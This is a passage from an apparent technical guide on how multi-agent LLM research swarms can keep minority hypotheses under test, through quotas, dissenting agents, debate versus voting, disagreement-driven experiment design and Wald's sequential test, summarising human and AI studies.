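The other main weakness of a quota is that it keeps assigning runs to hypotheses that the evidence has already ruled out. Suppose a swarm has ten hypotheses and a floor of 5 percent for each. The nine less favoured hypotheses take 45 of every 100 runs. If tests have refuted six of those nine, 30 of every 100 runs still go to refuted hypotheses. The Supervisor's rule has the same flaw, since it treats a negative result as a reason to investigate further.

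AutoScientists keeps a register of dead ends, which records each failed direction, the change in score and the reason for rejecting it. The register saves runs, but it can also lead agents to abandon a good idea whose first test failed for a fixable reason. Wen and colleagues make the same criticism of searches guided only by scores. The recorded reason helps agents see whether the hypothesis failed or only the code did. The Codex prompt sensibly lets agents reopen a blocked route if they have a materially new test.

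An operator can combine the two by removing the individual floor for each refuted hypothesis and keeping a small allowance that the refuted hypotheses share for retests. In the example with ten hypotheses, a shared 2 percent for the six refuted ones would free 28 of every 100 runs, and the three live rivals would keep their 5 percent each. This approach depends on the swarm judging refutations correctly, and a swarm that favours one hypothesis may be too quick to declare the others refuted.

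## Assigning an agent to argue against the favoured view

Even with a quota, a swarm can declare a rival hypothesis refuted too early. One old remedy is a *devil's advocate*, a group member assigned to argue against the favoured view whatever they believe. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and dropped it in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In human groups, assigned opposition usually leads to better decisions than seeking consensus, but sincere disagreement seems to work better still. Among language models, argument alone has added little, and critics have helped less than an agent with the responsibility and power to act.

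### Three dissenters in one dispute

Suppose nine agents are training a small model to mark exam answers. When they remove the hardest training examples, the model's accuracy rises by three points. Most of the agents think the hard examples had wrong labels, so removing them removed errors. A rival explanation is that the hard examples were long, and without them the model gets through more examples in the same training time.

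An *attacker* must find fault with the label hypothesis, and it objects that the gain comes from a single run. The other agents repeat the run, see the gain again and consider the objection answered. Nobody has mentioned length as another explanation, because the attacker didn't have to offer one.

An *advocate* agent defends the length hypothesis. To test it, the advocate proposes removing long examples whose labels are correct, which should help just as much if length is what matters. But the operator had to know about this rival hypothesis to assign an advocate to it, and the advocate would keep defending it after a bad result.

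A *sincere dissenter* favours the length hypothesis because, while fixing a bug, it noticed that the successful run had processed a third more examples than usual. It proposes the same test without being told to, and gives up the hypothesis if the test doesn't support it.

Management researchers use "devil's advocacy" mainly for the role of attacking a proposal. When someone also defends a counterproposal, as the advocate does, they call the method "dialectical inquiry".

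### Assigned opposition in human groups

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both techniques with ordinary consensus. Groups worked on a business case, and judges rated their assumptions and plans. Groups with assigned opposition made better decisions, but their members were less satisfied with the process. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) used new data and found that groups with assigned opposition made significantly better recommendations than their members did on average when working individually, but consensus groups showed no such gain.

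Later results conflict on which technique is better. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, applied the 1986 design to a business game, with 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested the most in factories and research. Chanin and Simko counted this as better long-term planning, although spending more doesn't guarantee better results. Their participants preferred structured argument to consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result.

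Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies spanning half a century and found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry.

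Researchers often cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments, as evidence that assigned opposition improves decisions. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, accept that result but point out that all members of a group in those experiments received the same information. Looking at a problem from two sides may help each person think better, so the improvement doesn't show that opposition makes people share facts that only they know.

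Greitemeyer and colleagues gave the members of three-person groups different facts about three options. Each member argued for one assigned option, and the members swapped options during the discussion so that every fact had a chance to come up. These groups mentioned more facts than groups with free discussion did, and over four decisions they mentioned more and more of the facts that only one member knew. However, their decisions did not improve significantly with practice.

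### When the dissenter means it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. In a first experiment, four people at a table communicated only by computer, and each proposed compensation for an injured person. The participants all favoured a low sum. In some groups, they read scripted messages from a member who wanted a high sum. The messages were identical, but some participants believed the member meant them, and others knew the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate.

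People who faced sincere dissent afterwards listed thoughts on both sides of the issue. Those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position, so the devil's advocate seems to have reassured them.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) had groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds with a scripted dissenter, after which the members wrote down as many solutions as they could. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose private views were unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. None of them significantly improved the number or quality of solutions, but a sincere dissenter with the same script did. One possible reason, suggested in *Spirituality & Health*, is that listeners know they can't persuade someone who is playing a part.

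These results conflict with the earlier ones less directly than they appear to. Nemeth and colleagues measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a group made the right decision. The management studies also combined devil's advocacy with a structured procedure, which may itself have helped.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, measured whether groups made the right decision. Groups of three students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of this information, in which the best candidate had three good and three bad points and the others had four good and two bad. The experimenters asked each student for a preference, then formed the groups based on those preferences.

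| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right, but those groups chose the best candidate only 26 percent of the time, and picking one of the four at random would succeed 25 percent of the time. The larger gain came from having a member who already favoured the right answer. The experimenters couldn't assign that role at random, because they relied on a few students preferring the best candidate despite misleading information. Those students may have differed from the others in ways that also helped their groups.

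A single dissenter worked as well as three members with three different favourites (44 and 43 percent). Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 percent of the facts instead of 54 percent. Disagreement helped mainly because it led people to discuss the best candidate more. A swarm operator can get facts into the open more directly by making every agent post all its information first. That nearly solved similar problems for language models in the evacuation experiments described earlier. Dissent would then matter less for sharing facts and more for getting neglected tests run.

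### Debate against a simple vote

In a typical *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. After a few rounds, the group votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of the benefit of debate comes from the vote alone. They gave five copies of a model seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense, and tried nine forms of debate that differed in length and in who read whose answers.

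| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents vote after the best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

The average exaggerates the harm that debate did to the Qwen agents because it includes a large drop on simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 percent of the time without debate and 76 percent after it. On the other six sets, both methods averaged about 73 percent, so debate took more time without improving average accuracy. Both models are small and old by late 2026, but the vote also matched or beat debate with a larger Qwen model on the two sets that Choi and colleagues tried.

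They explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like a set of counts, as in Zollman's simulations. Suppose each agent has three counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so it has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. In each round, it adds one count for every answer it reads, including its own. If it reads five answers, three are correct on average, so its expected counts become six and four, and its expected chance of being right is still 60 percent. A round with four correct answers would raise that chance to 70 percent, and a round with two would lower it to 50.

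Choi and colleagues prove that when an agent's neighbours have, on average, the same belief in the correct answer as the agent does, the agent's belief is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Voting, by contrast, amplifies a small advantage. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time, independently, their majority is right 68 percent of the time.

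Two assumptions limit how far this applies to minority hypotheses. Voting helps only if the correct answer is the one the agents are most likely to give. If each agent has a 40 percent chance of choosing the true hypothesis over a false one, a majority of five picks it only 32 percent of the time. The model also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so it leaves out how a decisive argument, or a fact that the others lack, could raise accuracy. In the experiments, though, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

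Choi and colleagues also tried protecting correct answers. In one version, an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, the Qwen group's average accuracy was 82.9 percent, compared with 70.8 percent in ordinary debate. This version needs the answer key and preserves lucky guesses, so the gain overstates how many good answers agents normally abandon during debate. Two practical versions favoured the majority's answer. They did better than ordinary debate but no better on average than voting at the start, and they would make it even harder for a correct minority answer to survive.

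### When a correct agent gives way

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among groups of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested ten combinations of agents on three sets of questions. After two rounds of debate, the group's vote was less accurate in 21 of the 30 cases. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent on a general knowledge test. The gains were mostly on school mathematics, perhaps because agents can check a calculation more easily than a claim about common sense.

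Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A correct agent was most likely to switch when no other agent agreed with it. Deferring is understandable then, because an answer that nobody else gives is often wrong, but this is how groups lose correct minority views. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents they would be rewarded only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

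Agents sometimes switch answers without any influence from the group. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) had five agents answer 4,900 questions separately, and they disagreed on 1,048, about one in five. The agents were then asked to reflect on their first answers alone. On the questions with usable records, they kept those answers in 3,277 of 5,200 cases, so more than a third changed without pressure from other agents. An experiment that counts every switch in a debate as conformity will therefore exaggerate the group's influence.

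None of these debates had an assigned dissenter, so they provide only indirect evidence about that role. *RedDebate* (2025), which uses debates to make models' answers safer, includes a "devil" agent prompted to reject other agents' responses "regardless of their accuracy or validity". If an agent objects equally often to true and false claims, the fact that it objected gives the others no evidence about whether a claim is true. They have to judge the content of the objection, and they may be no better at that than at judging the original claim.

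*Minority Sentinel* (2026), which studies when to overturn a majority vote, tells one agent to be sceptical of groupthink and to change its answer only if it finds a genuine logical error in its own reasoning. This seems better suited to protecting a minority hypothesis than telling an agent to oppose the favoured view, because the agent can resist pressure without arguing against views it finds convincing. However, it can't create a dissenting view if the agent starts with the same favourite as everyone else.

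### Critics and agents in charge

Studies of AI teams suggest that criticism has little effect unless some agent is responsible for acting on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or popularity. The experiments concerned safety on work tasks, not the choice between hypotheses, and all the agents were Claude models.

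In one task, a manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With the model Mythos Preview, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, and five points or less with the two weakest.

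Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to close this gap:

- *Review:* another agent had to approve each programmer's work. The reviewer was a paired critic, a fellow programmer or the manager, and in some versions the reviewer also had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.
- *Shared responsibility:* every programmer's instructions said that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.
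- *A safety lead:* one programmer was responsible for safety from start to finish and could change any file.
- *A safety document:* the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

Neither review nor shared responsibility reliably closed the gap. A safety lead helped much more, though unevenly on two of the five models. Combining a lead with a document worked most reliably.

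The likely reason is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice the harm, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents, and for 76 percent of the improvement from a safety lead. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the behaviours directly, and a language model classified the behaviours. On a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

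A swarm could neglect a rival hypothesis in much the same way. Each agent may notice that nobody has tested it properly but carry on with its own work. A reviewer who writes "have we considered length?" leaves the test to someone else. By analogy, an operator could make one agent responsible for testing the rival hypothesis fairly, using the swarm's code and data. Nobody has shown that this works for hypotheses, but it is a more promising use of an agent than general criticism.

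### Can copies of one model sincerely disagree?

An operator can use a practical test of sincerity without settling whether language models believe anything. An agent dissents sincerely if it favours the rival hypothesis when asked in private, with no assigned role, and if new evidence could change its answer. Copies of one model can meet this standard. The five agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. But many of their answers were unstable, and an agent that favours a rival only by chance may drop it the next time it considers the question.

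In Nemeth's experiments, sincere and assigned dissenters used identical scripts, so sincere dissent worked better because of what the listeners believed about the dissenter. An operator could therefore assign the role without telling the other agents. They might then take the objections more seriously, and the experiment is easy to run. But language models may not respond to sincerity as people do, and convincing agents with reasons that the speaker would privately reject could also spread mistakes.

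Giving agents different professions is not enough either. Choi and colleagues assigned personas such as doctor, psychologist and programmer to copies of one model. On medical questions, debate did slightly better than a vote (84 against 82 percent). On school mathematics, where the roles included a lawyer and an economist, the vote scored 94 percent and the best form of debate 89. Expert personas reduced variety in the research proposals described earlier.

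### What to give a dissenter

Agents that see different evidence have a more lasting reason to disagree than a prompt can give them. An operator could divide the logs of earlier runs at random among the agents and ask each for its favourite hypothesis before they discuss the evidence. Some may favour the rival because their share of the logs supports it. The division should be random because an agent given only the results that favour the rival would be sincere but misinformed. Afterwards, all the agents should post everything they saw. Otherwise the operator creates a hidden-profile problem, like the pilot selection that most of the student groups with divided information got wrong.

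**A different model** may start with a different favourite, but models from different companies share many of their preferences and mistakes. The model's strength also matters. In Wynn and colleagues' general knowledge test, debate lowered the accuracy of three Llama agents by four points. When a weaker Mistral agent replaced one of them, the drop was eight points. A group with one agent each from GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral gained almost six points from debate but still scored only 63 percent, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83. An outside model is therefore more useful for proposing rival hypotheses and tests than for a debate that ends in a vote.

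A dissenter that can run its own experiments can add evidence instead of repeating an argument. Suppose the group gives the rival hypothesis a probability of 0.3, and a test points to the true hypothesis 80 percent of the time. If the rival is true, its probability rises to 0.63 when the test points to it and falls to 0.10 when the test points to the favourite, for an average of 0.52. If the favourite is true, its probability rises from 0.70 to 0.80 on average. Either way, the test moves the group toward the truth on average. In Choi and colleagues' model, a round of debate would on average leave the probabilities unchanged.

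A reserved budget of runs is the strongest substitute for a role prompt, especially for an agent that already has some reason to favour the rival hypothesis. The operator might set aside ten of the next 100 runs and let the dissenter decide how to use them without the others' approval. Unlike a plain quota, this makes one agent responsible for finding out why a run failed and deciding what to try next. A role prompt takes only a few messages, so it is still worth using to look for flaws, but it is not a reliable way to keep a hypothesis under test.

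A dissenting agent with its own budget can also mistake luck for evidence. If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of looking good in any one run, the chance that it looks good in at least one of ten independent runs is about 40 percent. The dissenter should therefore report all ten runs, and another agent should repeat the best one before the group changes course.

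## Choosing experiments on which the hypotheses disagree

Every agent, including a dissenter with a budget of runs, has to decide what to test. In the exam-marking example, removing long examples with correct labels could distinguish between the two explanations, which repeating the successful run couldn't do. A swarm that looks for experiments that distinguish between hypotheses will test minority hypotheses whenever they make a different prediction, without anyone having to favour them.

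### Multiple working hypotheses

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that researchers with a single explanation grow fond of it, as parents do of a child, and begin to notice mainly the facts that fit. He proposed considering every reasonable explanation from the start and developing them side by side. Several may turn out to be partly true. In his example, rivers, glaciers and movements of the Earth's crust may all have helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes.

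In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this into a routine in *Strong Inference*. A researcher lists the alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, runs it, and repeats the process with the remaining hypotheses. Platt credited this method for the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics. That is weak evidence for the method, since he chose fields already known for their success. A single result seldom rules out a hypothesis for good, because the test may be faulty, as Palmer's was with the ulcer bacteria. Statistical versions of the method therefore lower the probability of a hypothesis instead of rejecting it outright.

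### How one result can reverse the order

Suppose a swarm gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Experiment A has a 0.9 chance of success under all three, so neither outcome would change the swarm's probabilities. Experiment B has a different chance of success under each hypothesis.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
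| Chance that B succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight if B succeeds | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Weight if B fails | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The last row is calculated by multiplying each weight by the chance of failure under that hypothesis, which gives 0.07, 0.18 and 0.05, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.30. One failure puts the minority hypothesis in the lead. A swarm seeking a good result might well prefer A, because it is more likely to succeed (90 percent against 70), and would never find this out.

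### Finding the separating experiment

*Query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, doesn't require weights on the hypotheses. A program trains several models that all fit the data so far, uses each to predict the result of every possible next experiment, and runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most.

*Expected information gain* also takes the weights into account. For an experiment x with possible results y, it is

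EIG(x) = H(weights now) − Σ P(y) · H(weights after y)

where H is Shannon entropy. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, traces the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. For experiment A it is zero. For B, the entropy is 1.16 bits beforehand, 0.56 after a success and 1.36 after a failure, so the expected gain is 0.36 bits. A failure leaves the swarm less certain than it was, but it is still useful, because the earlier confidence was misplaced.

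Choosing experiments by information gain protects a minority hypothesis less as its weight falls. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, experiment B has an information gain of only 0.03 bits, and the program will probably choose another experiment. If the starting weights reflect only one language model's plausibility estimates, an operator could set a minimum weight, such as 0.1, when choosing experiments. A committee with equal votes avoids this problem, but one absurd member can create large disagreements wherever its predictions are wrong.

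Both methods need rival hypotheses to begin with. A *diversified ensemble* produces them by training several models together with a penalty for agreeing on new inputs:

loss = Σ (error of model k on known data) + λ · Σ (agreement of models j and k on new inputs)

The first sum runs over the models and the second over pairs of them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose every training photo of a cow shows grass and every photo of a camel shows sand. One model may learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and a photo of a cow on sand will distinguish them. Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses this approach. An operator could try the same thing by prompting an agent for an explanation that fits every result so far but predicts the opposite outcome for the next experiment.

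### What disagreement does for an average

A swarm can also average its members' predictions instead of choosing between them. In the 1990s, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed exactly how much disagreement is then worth. If the members predict fᵢ with weights wᵢ that add up to one, their average is f̄ and the true value is y, then

(f̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

By the *ambiguity decomposition*, an ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement. If three agents with equal weights predict scores of 8, 9 and 13 and the true score is 10, the average squared error and the disagreement are both 4.7, so the group's average prediction is exactly right.

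More disagreement doesn't always make the group more accurate. If the third agent predicts 19 instead of 13, disagreement rises to 24.7, but the average member's squared error rises to 28.7, and the group's goes from 0 to 4. The average also doesn't always beat the best member. If the true score had been 13, the third agent would have been right and the group would have been off by three points. The formula applies only to averages and squared errors, and a swarm trying to find out which of two mechanisms is real can't average them.

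### LLM-AutoSciLab

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, built a system that uses disagreement to find hidden laws, such as the formula for the speed of a reaction. The system chooses the conditions of each experiment, and a simulator returns the result. For formulas, it works as follows:

1. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposes formulas in batches of five. A program discards those that don't run and groups the rest by structure, ignoring their constants. It stops when a new batch changes the Shannon entropy of the groups by less than 0.1, or after 20 samples.
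2. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, reads a summary of the groups and all past results. It names a main hypothesis, several alternatives and the ranges of conditions most likely to separate them.
3. The program scores conditions within those ranges by the standard deviation of the logarithms of the formulas' predictions. It then runs a small, varied set of experiments where the formulas disagree.
4. The new results join the data, and the program periodically refits the formulas.
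5. The program also refits the leading formula to random resamples of the data. If the resulting predictions are unstable, it keeps looking for disagreement. Once they are stable enough, it switches to refining the leader.

The last step can end the search for rivals too early. Suppose all the data come from low concentrations, where a reaction speeds up in proportion to the concentration. A straight line will fit every resample almost perfectly, so confidence will be high, even though a curve that levels off at higher concentrations fits the data just as well. A stable fit across resamples shows that the data determine the constants in the leading formula, but a rival formula may still be the true one.

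Kabra and colleagues tested the system on altered laws of physics (the NewtonBench benchmark), enzyme reactions and networks of genes that switch one another on and off.

| Problem | Measure | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered physics | Correct form of the law | 67.6% | 24.5% (Bayesian optimisation) |
| Enzyme reactions | Correct form of the law | 35.1% | 31.6% (disagreement within a fixed list of mechanisms) |
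| Gene networks | Whole network correct | 31.1% | 6.7% (GIES, a program that analyses fixed data) |

The enzyme result is the most informative, because the runner-up also chose experiments on which its hypotheses disagreed. It differed from LLM-AutoSciLab mainly in using a fixed list of mechanisms written in advance. On easy reactions, which follow standard mechanisms, the runner-up did better (78 against 56 percent). On hard ones it found no correct laws, while LLM-AutoSciLab found 43 percent of them. When both systems choose experiments this way, having the right hypothesis on the list seems to matter more.

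However, the percentages imply that the two systems faced different mixtures of tasks. The fixed list's figures are consistent with 38 tasks, three of them hard, and LLM-AutoSciLab's with 57 tasks, 21 of them hard. Applying LLM-AutoSciLab's rates to the 38-task mixture gives it an average of 31.7 percent, practically a tie. LLM-AutoSciLab still leads on a looser measure that requires only accurate predictions (about 51 against 39 percent).

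When Kabra and colleagues removed the disagreement rule, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of problem. Sampling many hypotheses was important in the physics tasks, where the laws deliberately differ from the textbook versions, because without it the language model drifted back to the textbook laws. They estimate that the best rival methods that chose their own experiments needed roughly two to five times as many experiments to match the system, although GIES needed only 1.3 times as many on gene networks.

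The system's memory can include a score that compares a formula with the true law, and the system keeps an earlier formula if its score was clearly better. Access to this score could inflate the reported results, because a real laboratory would not have it.

### Disagreement against random choice

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent is closer to the textbook method. It gives each formula a weight based on how well it fits, with a penalty for extra constants, and picks the experiment with the largest weighted variance between the formulas' predictions:

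V(x) = Σ wₘ(μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

Here μₘ(x) is formula m's prediction and μ̄(x) is the weighted average of the predictions. This is much quicker to compute than the exact information gain. On 12 simulated enzyme reactions, with 15 observations each, choosing experiments this way gave about a third of the prediction error that random choice did.

Murphy also reran LLM-AutoSciLab on the enzyme benchmark, giving it and the Model Discovery Agent the same newer language model. After 25 experiments, the Model Discovery Agent passed 78 percent of the runs and LLM-AutoSciLab 16 percent. Kabra and colleagues had allowed 60 experiments in their main comparison, so having fewer experiments may explain part of the gap. The Model Discovery Agent also began with nine standard mechanisms from which the benchmark builds many of its laws. With only ten experiments, LLM-AutoSciLab's final selection step wrongly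 compared some formulas' scores on training data with other formulas' scores on new data. Correcting this cut its error about ninefold, so a system can run the right experiments and still select the wrong formula.

*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between candidate equations to choose experiments on systems that change over time. A language model suggests up to three sets of mathematical operations, a conventional program fits an equation with each, and the next experiment starts where the equations' predicted paths diverge most. If two equations predict values ten units apart, at least one must be wrong by five or more, whatever the result. The method recovered the true structure of 26 of 30 test systems, compared with 23 when it chose starting points at random, but that difference could easily be luck.

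LLM-ACES uses only the current round's equations to choose an experiment, but it stores all earlier ones and rescores them after each new result. This helps minority hypotheses, because an equation that scored poorly in round two can still score best in round ten.

*ATLAS* (2026), which tries to identify the learning algorithm a simulated agent uses from its behaviour, reports a larger gain. Choosing experiments by disagreement required about a tenth as many experiments as choosing them at random, and it also beat using experiments designed by experts.

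Choosing experiments by disagreement does not guarantee good results, though. In Abhyankar and colleagues' tests on one benchmark, a standard query-by-committee program recovered 23 percent of equation structures, while a program guided by prediction error recovered 62 percent and LLM-ACES up to 71 percent. The quality of the committee's hypotheses probably matters as much as the rule for choosing experiments.

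### Can agents pick these experiments themselves?

In most of these systems, a program makes the final choice of experiment. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested whether language models can make that choice themselves. Ten models each had five experiments to work out which of 20 known mechanisms drove a simulated chemical reaction. After every experiment, a fitting tool reported how well each mechanism explained the data.

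Three of the ten models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) did better than a program that spread its five experiments evenly over the possible conditions. Most of the others did worse. Another program, which estimated the information gain of 100 possible experiments by simulating each under every mechanism, beat all ten models.

The weaker models usually identified which mechanisms were still plausible, and most could describe how the mechanisms differed, but they had more trouble designing a test based on those differences. In one case, two models had narrowed the list to the same few mechanisms, one of which needed extra substrate (the starting material) to keep the reaction going. One model proposed running the reaction with very little substrate, which should stall it only under that mechanism. The other proposed adding product to see whether the reaction would "reset",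 which had little to do with how the mechanisms differed.

Across the ten models, those that scored higher on designing experiments to separate the hypotheses also tended to do better at the task (rank correlation 0.92). Other language models gave those scores, and one of two human experts agreed with the scores only moderately. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to go through the reasoning step by step, the models' written predictions became more specific, but none of the models became clearly more accurate at finding the mechanism.

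For a swarm, this suggests letting a program choose the experiment where possible. The agents could propose experiments and write down the chance of each result under every live hypothesis, including the ones they don't favour. The program would then compute each experiment's information gain. This is harder than comparing formulas, because a swarm's hypotheses are often sentences, and weaker models may estimate the chances poorly. All the systems above worked on simulated problems with exact predictions, so they don't show how well this would work for a swarm.

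### When every hypothesis is wrong

A hypothesis's weight measures only how plausible it is relative to the others on the list. Suppose a method succeeds 20 percent of the time, but the only two hypotheses put its success rate at 60 and 70 percent. After four successes in 20 trials, the weight of the 60 percent hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.98, even though a true rate of 60 percent would produce a result that low only about once in 3,000 sets of 20 trials. Hypotheses that all come from one language model may well share a false assumption in this way, and comparing their predictions will not reveal which experiment would expose it.

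The remedy is to check the leading hypothesis's predictions against the results, as well as comparing it with its rivals. The Model Discovery Agent does this and prompts its language model for new formulas when the median error is too large. In one run, it added three formulas after 15 observations, and one of them immediately became the leading hypothesis and sharply reduced the error. Because the check uses the median, a single revealing failure may not trigger a search for new formulas.

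With 15 observations, adding hypotheses let the full system pass 33 percentage points more of the enzyme runs than a version limited to the nine standard mechanisms. Both versions passed every run in which the true law was one of the nine. The search is still limited to hypotheses the language model generates. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) reports the same bottleneck in its own, similar system.

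### When the disagreement is only noise

An experiment can have an unpredictable result and still be uninformative. If it succeeds half the time under all three hypotheses, its result doesn't help the swarm tell which one is true. A program that looks for uncertain outcomes would still choose this experiment over B. Information gain avoids this mistake by subtracting the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if the swarm knew which hypothesis was true.

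Disagreement can also come from poorly measured constants. Two versions of the same formula, fitted to three data points, may differ more than two rival formulas do. Abhyankar and colleagues warn that implausible or unstable equations can dominate the score they use and lead to uninformative experiments. When language models make the predictions, an operator can ask for each one several times. If the predictions from one hypothesis vary as much as those from different hypotheses, the disagreement is probably noise.

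Noisy results make rival hypotheses harder to tell apart. When Kabra and colleagues added moderate noise to the gene experiments, their system recovered far fewer complete networks, although it still found many individual links.

### When no affordable experiment separates them

Sometimes two hypotheses predict the same result for every experiment the agents can run. Suppose a patient swallows 100 milligrams of a drug. If half of it reaches the blood and spreads through 20 litres, the concentration is 2.5 milligrams per litre. If all of it reaches the blood and spreads through 40 litres, the concentration is the same. Giving more pills won't show which hypothesis is right, but an injection will, because the whole dose then enters the blood. The first hypothesis then predicts 5 milligrams per litre, and the second still predicts 2.5.

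*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) gives agents a way to detect this. A program calculates how each prediction would change if each unknown quantity changed slightly. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the data can't determine those quantities. The program then checks whether this holds for every experiment of the permitted kind. An agent that has stopped making progress learns whether to keep searching, run a better experiment of the same kind, or find a different kind. In the drug example, the program recommended the injection. Of 62 standard test systems, 60 didn't need a different kind of experiment, so the problem may be uncommon, at least in textbook equations. The method examines only the unknown quantities within one model, so comparing entirely different models would take further work.

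The problem affects how people judge AI agents. Shetty and Braga-Neto found two simulated worlds in a physics benchmark where the top grade for explanation depended on a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. All 15 models that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with five of nine in the other worlds.

More often, a separating experiment exists but takes too much computing. The benchmarks above don't show this problem because all their experiments take the same amount. An operator can compare experiments by expected information gain per hour of computing. Suppose experiment B tak 40 hours, and a one-hour pilot on a smaller model succeeds with probability 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 under the three hypotheses. The pilot's expected gain is only 0.019 bits, but that is twice B's gain per hour. Repeating the pilot helps only if the small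 model behaves like the large one. If it doesn't, 40 pilots will mislead in the same way, and the swarm may drop the minority hypothesis without testing it on the large model.

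## Deciding when to drop a hypothesis and how to record dissent

A swarm has to stop testing a losing hypothesis at some point, however well it chooses its experiments. Every run on that hypothesis uses budget that could go to other work, and a group that never settles can't build on what it has learned. If two explanations of a training result call for different designs, a swarm that keeps both alive has to do all later work twice. Some of Zollman's simulated groups were still divided after 10,000 rounds. A fixed period of protection, like the Station's 60 ticks, does end, but it lasts as long for a hypothesis that is failing badly as for one that is about to succeed.

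A better rule bases the decision to drop a hypothesis on the results. The operator should choose the rule before any results come in, since agents may otherwise demand more evidence for a hypothesis they dislike.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule during the Second World War. His *sequential test* compares two definite claims, for example that a new method beats the baseline in 80 percent of runs (a good method) or in only 40 percent (a poor one). After each run, a program computes the likelihood ratio

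Λ = P(all results so far, if the method is good) / P(all results so far, if it is poor)

The operator picks two error rates: α, the acceptable chance of accepting a poor method, and β, the acceptable chance of dropping a good one. The program then does one of three things:

- It accepts the method if Λ rises to (1 − β)/α.
- It drops the method if Λ falls to β/(1 − α).
- Otherwise, it orders another run.

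With both error rates at 5 percent, the thresholds are 19 (0.95/0.05) and about 0.053 (0.05/0.95). In the example, each success doubles the ratio (0.8/0.4) and each failure divides it by three (0.2/0.6). The table shows two methods that start with the same two results.

| Run | Method A | Ratio for A | Method B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.33 | Failure | 0.33 |
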